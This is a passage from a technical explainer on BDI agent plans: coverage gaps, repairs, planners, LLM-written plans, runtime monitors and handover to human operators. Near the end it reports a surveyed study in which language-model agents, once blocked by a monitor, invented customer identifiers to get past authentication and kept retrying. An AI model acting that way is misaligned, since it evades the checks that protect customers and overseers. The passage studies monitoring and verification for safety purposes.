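4. It turns to the second task again and is now at site 1, but it has already used its plan for that position.

The remaining plans for site 2 need the rover to be at base or at site 2, so the rules allow the agent to drop the task. If the agent waited until the first task brought the rover back to base, the `at_base` plan would apply.

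Archibald and colleagues used Storm to find the strategy with the least travel, which was to complete one visit and then the other. They could minimise travel because they assumed every move succeeds. If the rover might never reach the goal, Storm and PRISM would treat the expected travel as infinite.

A programmer can enforce the safe order by putting both visits into one plan, as in the repair of the drone that analysed dust and took photographs. A more complicated strategy is harder to use because PRISM returns a choice for every state of the model, and CAN-verify can't yet present these choices in terms that a programmer could use without understanding the underlying bigraphs.

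The rover's library can also be repaired by retrying. A declarative goal such as `goal(done_2, experiment_2, false)` restarts the event whenever the attempt gets stuck, which makes all three plans available again. But if both tasks have such a goal, each can keep moving the rover away before the other runs its experiment. The agent would no longer run out of plans, but under the worst strategy it would drive back and forth forever, so the lowest probability of success would still be 0.

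The packing robot doesn't retry endlessly because its goals end when a product drops or decays. A retry also works only if something changes between attempts. A second scan may succeed by chance, but trying again to start a broken car will fail.

### Changing a plan or its guard

If no order works but the necessary actions exist, the programmer has to change the library. Widening a guard can be enough if it is narrow only because of a preference, as in the transport example from Padgham and Singh. Narrowing a guard can stop the agent from starting a plan that will fail after causing changes that are hard to reverse, but it doesn't give the agent a new way to succeed.

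When the environment has undone an earlier step, a plan can restore the missing condition. The conference agent could respond to a cancelled booking like this:

```
get_onboard : flight_booked                           <- go_to_airport; flying
get_onboard : not flight_booked & budget_allowed
              & flight_available                      <- book_flight; go_to_airport; flying
```

The second plan repeats the steps of the first because the CAN tools exclude recursive plans, so it can't book a flight and then raise `get_onboard` again. It also handles only one cancellation. If the airline can cancel at any time, the backward search will still report that the environment can prevent the trip. The engineer could limit the number of cancellations in the model or estimate how likely they are, but would need evidence for either.

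### Learning guards from experience

An agent can also adjust its guards by recording when its plans succeed. Singh, Sardiña and colleagues (2010) replaced fixed guards with decision trees, which predict a plan's chance of success by testing one fact after another. In the short travel program, the agent could learn a tree that predicts the car plan will fail without `car_functional`, the condition its guard omits. The agent chooses plans at random, favouring those with a higher predicted chance of success, so it sometimes tries a less promising plan and learns from the result.

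Learning is difficult in a goal-plan tree because a plan can fail through no fault of its own. If the agent chooses the wrong plan for a subgoal, the plan above it fails too, and its record gets worse. An earlier project by some of the same researchers, Airiau, Padgham and colleagues, in *Incorporating Learning in BDI Agent*, compared three ways of dealing with this:

- learn all the decision trees at the same time, using all the data;
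- learn the lower trees first, and start on the higher ones only when those are ready;
- start using the predictions after only five to ten attempts, choosing plans according to how often they have succeeded.

Their test library had 17 plans in a tree four levels deep, and six true-or-false facts described the world. Every guard started as `true`. For the first two methods, the agent collected 100 results before using a tree.

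In the 2010 study, Singh and colleagues tested two extreme approaches to learning, found that each had advantages in some situations, and proposed a compromise. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues later added a measure of confidence that determines how much the agent relies on what it has learned, so that it can learn again when conditions change. They demonstrated the method on an energy-management controller. In *Enhancing the Adaptation of BDI Agents Using Learning Techniques*, Airiau, Padgham and colleagues discuss using experience to improve guards that a programmer has already written.

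These experiments measured how well agents choose among existing plans. Learning can't fill a coverage gap, because it can't supply a missing plan. When every guard starts as `true`, all relevant plans are applicable everywhere, so a gap shows up only as a situation where every plan has a poor record. An engineer could search the trees for such situations, but only where the agent has tried its plans often enough, and each failed attempt on a real machine may waste time or cause damage. If a guard changes during operation, an earlier model check also no longer describes the agent. The engineer could stop the learning, convert the trees into fixed guards and check those.

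### A repair that hides the failure

The simplest way to close a coverage gap is a catch-all plan, whose guard always holds. The short travel program shows how such a repair can satisfy a model checker and make the agent worse. Xu and colleagues did not publish this repair, but its effects follow from the CAN rules:

```
travel : own_car & driving_distance  <- start_car; driving
travel : true                        <- notify_organiser
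```

The new action has no precondition and adds the belief `organiser_notified`. Before the repair, the agent arrived from one of the eight starting points and failed from the other seven. The table shows the results after the repair, first with the guard `true` and then with a narrower guard.

| Beliefs at the start | Cases | Original program | Catch-all with guard `true` | Catch-all with narrower guard |
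|---|---|---|---|---|
| `own_car` or `driving_distance` missing | 6 | fails | notifies | notifies |
| Both present, `car_functional` missing | 1 | fails | notifies | notifies |
| All three present | 1 | arrives | arrives or notifies | arrives |

With the guard `true`, every execution from the eight starting points ends without failure, and the coverage of `travel` rises from 25% to 100%. But a CAN agent may choose any applicable plan, so an agent with a working car near the venue can notify the organiser and stay at home. The repaired program therefore no longer guarantees arrival in the one case where the original did.

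The guard ¬(own_car ∧ driving_distance ∧ car_functional) restores the guarantee, because the catch-all no longer applies when the agent can drive. All eight cases still end without failure. If the agent lacks only `car_functional`, it may try the car before it notifies the organiser.

Outside this model, the engine might fail to start even though the agent believes the car works. With the narrower guard, the catch-all wouldn't apply in that case, and the agent would have no fallback. The programmer could make the agent delete `car_functional` when a start fails, which would make the catch-all applicable. In a language that always takes the first applicable plan, the guard `true` would keep both the guarantee and the fallback, as long as the catch-all stayed below the car plan.

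CAN-verify's built-in check for success can't distinguish the good repair from the bad one, because it counts a sent apology as a completed trip. The property "eventually at_venue" does distinguish them. The programmer could also state the goal in the program itself, after renaming the event of the two plans to `get_there`:

```
travel : true  <- goal(at_venue, get_there, organiser_notified)
```

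The event now succeeds only if the agent arrives, and fails once the agent has notified the organiser. If the guard were `true`, the built-in checks would reveal the fault by reporting that an agent with a working car can either succeed or fail.

Every repair therefore needs a new search, which must check whether the goal is achieved as well as whether the agent completes a plan. Search time varies widely. In the 2021 packing study, building the graph took 52 seconds for a robot that alternated between products and almost five hours for the slowest random strategy, even though that strategy's graph had only 697 states.

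## Acting when no written plan applies

Some gaps remain after testing, model checking and repair. An engineer may have judged a situation too unlikely to need a plan, or may have excluded it from the model by mistake. If it occurs, the agent can wait for a guard to become true, obtain a new plan, or stop and hand control to a person.

### Waiting for a guard to hold

An agent with several intentions can work on one while another is blocked. Waters and colleagues measured how much this helps. Each simulated agent had ten tasks, each a goal-plan tree five levels deep with coverage gaps in two places. The gaps came from preparatory effects, which the environment could undo. The researchers varied the trees' coverage and how quickly the environment changed.

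The researchers began with two common rules for choosing the next intention. First-in-first-out finishes tasks in order of arrival, and round robin takes one step of each task in turn. Neither rule tests any guards, so the agent may turn to a task whose next subgoal has no applicable plan, and the subgoal fails at once. They then made the agent skip such tasks and return to them later. If every task is blocked, the agent picks one by the original rule and failure recovery begins.

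| Rule for the next task | Mean success without skipping | Mean success with skipping |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | 0.825 | 0.951 |
| Round robin | 0.728 | 0.909 |
| Lowest coverage first | not tested | 0.963 |

The rule in the last row prioritizes the task with the lowest extended coverage, because that task's guards seldom hold and the agent should act on it when they do. Waters and colleagues set out to test this idea and were surprised that skipping accounted for most of the improvement. Prioritizing by coverage added only 1.2 percentage points to first-in-first-out with skipping, though it added as much as 14 points for fragile libraries in fast-changing environments.

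Skipping also works better when the agent has more tasks. Suppose each of n tasks is waiting for a guard that holds with probability c, independently of the others. The probability that the agent can advance at least one of them is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With c = 0.1, this is 41% for five tasks and over 99.9% for eighty. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents many tasks of the same type and redrew every environment variable each time an agent raised a subgoal. With eighty tasks, first-in-first-out with skipping succeeded 99% of the time, 57 percentage points more than without skipping.

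The test trees were artificial. Each plan had at most one subgoal, and no two plans for a goal overlapped, so failure recovery had fewer alternatives to try than in many real programs. The simulated environment also made waiting more effective than it would be for some real faults, because a variable that had become false could become true again by chance, while a broken gripper would not repair itself.

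The simulation also had no penalty for waiting. Waters and colleagues give the example of an agent shutting down a malfunctioning nuclear reactor, which should try another approach immediately instead of hoping that conditions improve. They suggest either never pausing urgent tasks or waiting only until a plan higher in the tree becomes applicable.

The skipping rule tests only the guards for the next subgoal. It would not prevent the deadlock between the drone's dust and photo tasks, because by then the agent has already chosen both plans, and the false conditions are preconditions of actions.

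### Planning from action descriptions

If waiting won't help, the agent may be able to construct a plan from steps it already knows. AgentSpeak(PL), the language by Meneguzzi and Luck in which an agent can call a planner, does this as a last resort. Suppose the conference agent has no car and no budget for a flight. Its library contains three small plans that the programmer wrote for other purposes:

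```
buy_ticket    : at_home                  (adds has_ticket)
go_to_station : at_home                  (deletes at_home, adds at_station)
take_train    : at_station & has_ticket  (deletes both, adds at_venue)
```

No plan for `travel` combines them. If the programmer has specified `at_venue` as the state to reach, the method described in *Planning in BDI agents* works as follows:

1. The agent tries the written plans for the goal. When none works, it reaches the fallback plan, which comes last in the library and has the guard `true`.
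2. The fallback plan turns the belief base into a starting state and `at_venue` into a target. Each existing plan becomes a possible step, with its guard as the precondition and the effects that the programmer noted beside it.
3. The planner searches for a sequence of steps. If it tries `go_to_station` first, it reaches a state in which the agent is at the station without a ticket and no step is possible. It backtracks, tries `buy_ticket` first, and finds that `go_to_station` and `take_train` then lead to the venue.
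4. The agent turns the sequence into a new plan, works out its guard and starts to execute it. The guard here is `at_home`, since the plan itself produces everything else it needs.
5. It adds the plan to the library, so it need not search again the next time.

The planner makes its mistake in step 3 only in simulation. An agent that experimented in the real world would be stuck at the station. Planning is therefore most useful when actions are hard to reverse or use up something valuable.

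Planning can be slow because the planner may have to examine a large share of the possible states. Good planners usually avoid this, but the agent can't be sure in advance that it will get an answer quickly.

In *Real-Time BDI Agents*, Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that first searches its library for a plan whose precondition holds and which meets the goal's deadline. If it finds none, it calls a planner that accounts for how long actions take, then stores the result. The agent gives up if the planner fails.

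The implementation ignores the time spent planning. It checks that the plan's duration fits within the deadline, whereas a deployed agent needs

planning time + execution time ≤ time left

Limited computing capacity can also be an obstacle. In one test, the planner found a plan for two robots that would take 600 time units, but at the fourth step their combined actions needed more computing capacity than the system had. The agent detected this only when it tried to schedule the plan. Traldi and colleagues demonstrated their design in a video game and did not measure how often planning achieved a goal that would otherwise have failed.

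### Using the existing library in new plans

A planner can look for a way to make the guard of a written plan true, rather than plan all the way to the final goal. The agent then follows the written plan from there. For instance, when an airline cancels the conference agent's booking, the planner only has to restore `flight_booked` for the written boarding plan to apply again.

Another method, which *Planning in BDI agents* attributes to de Silva and co-workers, produces plans made up entirely of goals. The agent chooses a written plan for each goal when it reaches that goal, so it keeps the benefit of failure recovery. The method gives the planner φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ, the formula from the coverage test, as the goal's precondition. As in the coverage test, the formula can hold even when a subgoal further down has a gap. Before using a new plan, the method therefore checks that the agent can break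 it down into actions.

Such plans can contain wasted steps. In the survey's example, a Mars rover analyses several rocks and sends the results to its lander. If the plan is built from whole experiments, the rover breaks its connection after reporting on one rock and immediately re-establishes it for the next. The method removes these redundant steps by replacing the experiment goals with some of their parts.

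CANPlan, an extension of CAN, uses a planner to choose among written plans and creates no new ones. Before committing to a plan, the agent looks for a complete way to carry it out, including its subgoals. An agent booking a holiday can see in advance that the cheapest flight lands at a remote airport and that the taxi would leave too little money for a hotel. The conference agent would likewise reject its car plan when `car_functional` is missing, and choose the flight. CANPlan can avoid a gap further down the tree while an alternative remains, but not when every written plan leads to a gap.

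All these methods depend on correct descriptions of what each step needs and does. If the train operator no longer accepts the agent's type of ticket, the planner will still send the agent to the station. The generated guard is also reliable only if each step succeeds whenever that step's own guard holds. If `take_train` had a subgoal with a coverage gap, the new plan would have the same gap.

### Replacing an action that no longer works

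Action descriptions can become wrong as a machine wears out. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose that an agent keep a record of its actions and their expected results, and update it when an action stops working. An action begins as "functional", becomes "suspect" when it starts to fail, and becomes "deprecated" after repeated failures. These stages keep the agent from rewriting its plans because of one chance failure.

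Suppose a Mars rover has to drive from one waypoint to another, but something blocks the usual route. The rover detects that the drive is exceeding its time or energy limit and marks the action as deprecated. A planner looks for a replacement among the existing actions, such as a longer route. If that fails or would use too many resources, the rover uses machine learning to produce a new description of what it can do. The planner then patches the old plan, and the model checker AJPF checks the result.

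The work is a position paper, so the design has no test results. Taken literally, its published monitoring procedure compares an action's actual and expected results while the action is still running, and reports a failure if they differ. It would count a normal drive as a failure, because a rover halfway to its destination hasn't arrived yet. Stringer and colleagues also recommend separate conditions for success, failure and abort, which would solve this problem.

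They acknowledge that learning from failure is unsafe for some machines, such as autonomous drones. A second failed attempt to land can destroy the drone. In such cases, they would have the system make a controlled stop.

### Generating a plan for every state of knowledge

An engineer can avoid planning delays by generating the plans before deployment. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, does this with a logic that describes what agents can enforce. Unlike the operators A and E, ATL separates an agent's choices from anyone else's. The formula

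⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ

means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the agents outside the group do.

Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, gives a model checker one such goal and one description of what the agent knows. It turns the strategy the model checker returns into an AgentSpeak plan, with the agent's state of knowledge as the guard. It repeats this for every possible state of knowledge.

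In the test game, two robots on a grid of four rows and three columns have to meet at a treasure and mine it together. A robot may be unsure of its own position and of its partner's. What it knows about a row is a non-empty set of the four possible values, and there are 15 such sets. For a column there are 7. The two positions therefore give

(15 × 7)² = 11,025

states of knowledge, which is the number of plans that ATLantis generated for one robot. It took just under five minutes. The number explodes on larger grids. On a grid of ten rows and ten columns, the same calculation gives about 1.1 × 10¹² plans, which would take roughly 900 years at that speed.

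The generated guards cover every state of knowledge and never overlap, so this library has complete coverage by the usual measure. Its plans can still fail, because Léveillé counts a goal as achievable if a suitable action exists in each situation the agent considers possible, even if those actions differ. For example, a robot may not know whether the treasure is one square to its left or to its right. Each case has a winning move, so the goal counts as achievable, but a plan can contain only one of the two moves.

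The robots in the game can recover from a poor move because they choose a new plan after every observation. In the worked example, one robot wastes a turn because its plan is to move right when it is already at the edge of the grid. The approach requires an accurate model in which each combination of actions has exactly one result. If a wheel slips, a robot's real position may differ from the predicted one. Léveillé has tested the tool only on this game.

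### Plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan from an ordinary description of a task, without a formal description of the available actions, but someone still has to check whether the plan works. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate written plans into input for the model checker NuSMV. The plans came from a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers, and were not designed for BDI agents.

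The translation represents each fact as a true-or-false variable and each action as a rule that changes variables when its precondition holds. A counter keeps the actions in order. The language model also writes the property to check, normally that the goal eventually holds. For comparison, the researchers asked the same models to judge each plan directly.

| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy when there was a verdict | F1 score |
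|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepted. Accuracy excludes cases where translation errors stopped the check before it gave a verdict. If they counted as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking would fall to about 89%.

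GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged plans directly, and it took about a third of the time. The formal route, though, lets an engineer inspect the model and follow a counterexample step by step. But a proof is useful only if the model is right, and Ramani and colleagues found that some models passed the check without fully matching the plan's intent.

The encoding suggests one way this could happen. If an action's precondition is false, the rule may leave the variables unchanged. A plan with an impossible but unnecessary step could then still reach the goal in the model, although the agent would get stuck.

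*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, identifies translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote planning problems in the correct syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single benchmark, and newer models may do better.

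A BDI agent could avoid much of this translation, since its actions already have formal preconditions and effects. A language model would only have to propose a sequence of existing actions. An ordinary program could then check each step, provided the action descriptions are correct.

### Checking a plan that did not exist during verification

The simplest check of a new plan is to simulate it. The program starts from the current belief base, tests the first action's precondition, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. If every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end, the plan works as long as the agent runs it alone and nothing else changes. The simulation goes through the plan only once, so an agent can run it during operation.

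Simulation doesn't show whether the plan interferes with other tasks or fails when a sensor reading changes. Finding that out requires the model checker to search the agent's executions again with the new plan included. Some of the satellite and platoon checks took hours, which is far too long for an agent that has to respond immediately. In future work, Stringer and colleagues hope to identify changes that don't require a complete new check.

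According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle language-model plans of only 5 to 30 actions, whereas realistic software tasks may involve hundreds. They also note that checks before deployment require a finite, already written workflow, while most deployed agents plan as they go.

An alternative is to verify the limits on the planner instead of each plan. AgentVerify, one of the systems in the survey, treats the language model as a component that may make any choice at certain points, and checks the fixed program around it. AJPF similarly tries every combination of sensor readings. An engineer could do the same for AgentSpeak(PL) by letting the fallback plan perform any sequence of permitted actions in the model being checked. If no execution of that model violates a safety rule, no plan from the planner can violate it either, as long as the model is accurate.

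This method can't establish that the agent will achieve its goal. One permitted choice is to do nothing useful, so some executions in the model always fail. The method may also forbid too much, because an action that is dangerous in one plan can be necessary in another.

Many systems instead check each action just before the agent performs it. This prevents individual violations but can leave the agent with no permitted way to continue. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions by language-model agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents often invented a customer identifier to get past the authentication check, and they kept trying after the monitor blocked that too.

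Blocking an action creates something like a coverage gap, because it removes an option without supplying another. Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues found no system that replaces a whole section of a plan with one that meets all the constraints. They also caution that the customer-transaction result comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

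### Noticing when assumptions fail

A model check proves that the agent has a property, provided the environment behaves as the model assumes. A monitor can check those assumptions against what happens during operation. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers the agent's situation, although the agent may have done nothing wrong.

How soon a monitor can detect a violation depends on the assumption. These examples come from the agents discussed earlier.

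| Assumption | What the monitor needs | When it can detect a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is never both "landed" and "airborne" | The current readings | Immediately |
| A storm ends only after the drone has waited | The last two weather readings and the drone's last steps | As soon as the storm ends early |
| The robot's arm never fails more than twice in a row | A count of failed attempts | At the third failure |
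| The person in the rubble stays in one square | Two sightings of the same person | Only if the robot sees the person again elsewhere |
| An object eventually appears | Nothing is enough | Never, unless the engineer adds a deadline |

The last assumption is a problem because the object could always appear later. To monitor this assumption, an engineer has to replace "eventually" with a limit such as "within ten minutes" and repeat the model check with that limit.

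A monitor that relies on the agent's own sensors shares their errors, so detecting a faulty sensor may require independent evidence, such as readings from a second sensor.

Some monitors try to predict trouble. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues describe, uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from each state to the next. From these estimates it calculates the probability of reaching a forbidden state, and it raises a warning if that is too high. In driving tests it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms. With household agents it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. Because the estimates depend on past runs, they are least reliable in situations the agent has never met, where coverage gaps are also most likely to have gone unnoticed.

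Another signal is the agent's failure to find an applicable plan. Detecting this failure requires no extra model of the environment, but the signal comes only when the agent already needs a plan.

### Why a safe stop needs coverage too

Stopping may seem to need no plan, but a drone in the air can't simply stop. It has to land or hover, and which of those is possible depends on its situation. Suppose a programmer writes:

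```
stop : landed & not airborne  <- stop_motors
stop : airborne & not landed  <- land
```

An engineer checks these guards under the assumption that exactly one of the two readings is true, and finds that they cover every case it allows. The programmer then adds a monitor that raises `stop` whenever the assumption fails, either because both readings are true or because neither is. Neither plan applies in those cases.

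The mistake is to test the stop plans under the assumption whose failure triggers them. The usual coverage test looks for gaps only within D, the situations that should be possible. For a stop that begins when D fails, with guards σ₁ to σₘ, the formula should be

¬D ∧ ¬(σ₁ ∨ … ∨ σₘ)

If the agent also stops whenever an ordinary event has no applicable plan, it may need to stop inside D as well. The engineer should then leave D out and require the stop guards to cover every combination of beliefs.

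A third plan closes the gap in the example:

```
stop : true  <- descend_slowly
```

The slow descent works half a metre above the ground, where neither reading is true, and does little harm if the drone has already landed. It doesn't depend on the leg switch or the altimeter, either of which may have failed. However, if both sensors wrongly indicate that a flying drone has landed, the monitor detects nothing unusual and the first plan switches off the motors in mid-air. The programmer could avoid this by using the slow descent in every case.

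An applicable stop plan may still fail partway. For example, a drone over a lake has to turn back while it still has enough charge to reach the shore. The engineer can find the states from which the agent can still reach safety by running the backward search used to diagnose failures, with safe states as the goal. The agent must stay in these states during normal work, because once it leaves them, even a perfect monitor will raise the alarm too late.

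The agent also has to handle events after it has stopped, such as the satellite's thruster fault after an abort, because a satellite keeps moving and its hardware can still fail.

### Handing over to a person

A person may think of a response that the programmers didn't, but can't always take over immediately. If a monitor gives a warning before a dangerous event, a successful handover requires

warning time ≥ time for the person to understand and respond + time to carry out the response

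ProbGuard's longest warning without false alarms is 15.84 seconds, so an engineer can't assume that a driver will always have that much time. An explanation of why the agent can't proceed, like those the Explainer for the nuclear-store rover would provide, could help the driver respond faster.

The agent needs something safe to do in the meantime:

```
handover : operator_ready      <- transfer_control
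handover : not operator_ready  <- alert_operator; hold_position
```

These guards cover both cases as long as the agent always holds one belief or the other, but the second plan doesn't specify what to do if the operator never responds. The programmer can add a time limit, after which the agent performs a safe stop. The first plan can also fail, because the radio link may fail after the agent last checked that the operator was ready, so the agent should keep control until the operator confirms the transfer.

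Programmers can also leave the person out altogether. Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy on human approval when tested with AgentProof, a tool that checks the workflows of language-model agents before deployment. The sample is too small to establish how common the omission is. An engineer can find such a fault before the agent runs, but must know the machine to choose the time limit for a handover. A hovering drone uses its battery while it waits, so the limit has to leave enough charge to land.
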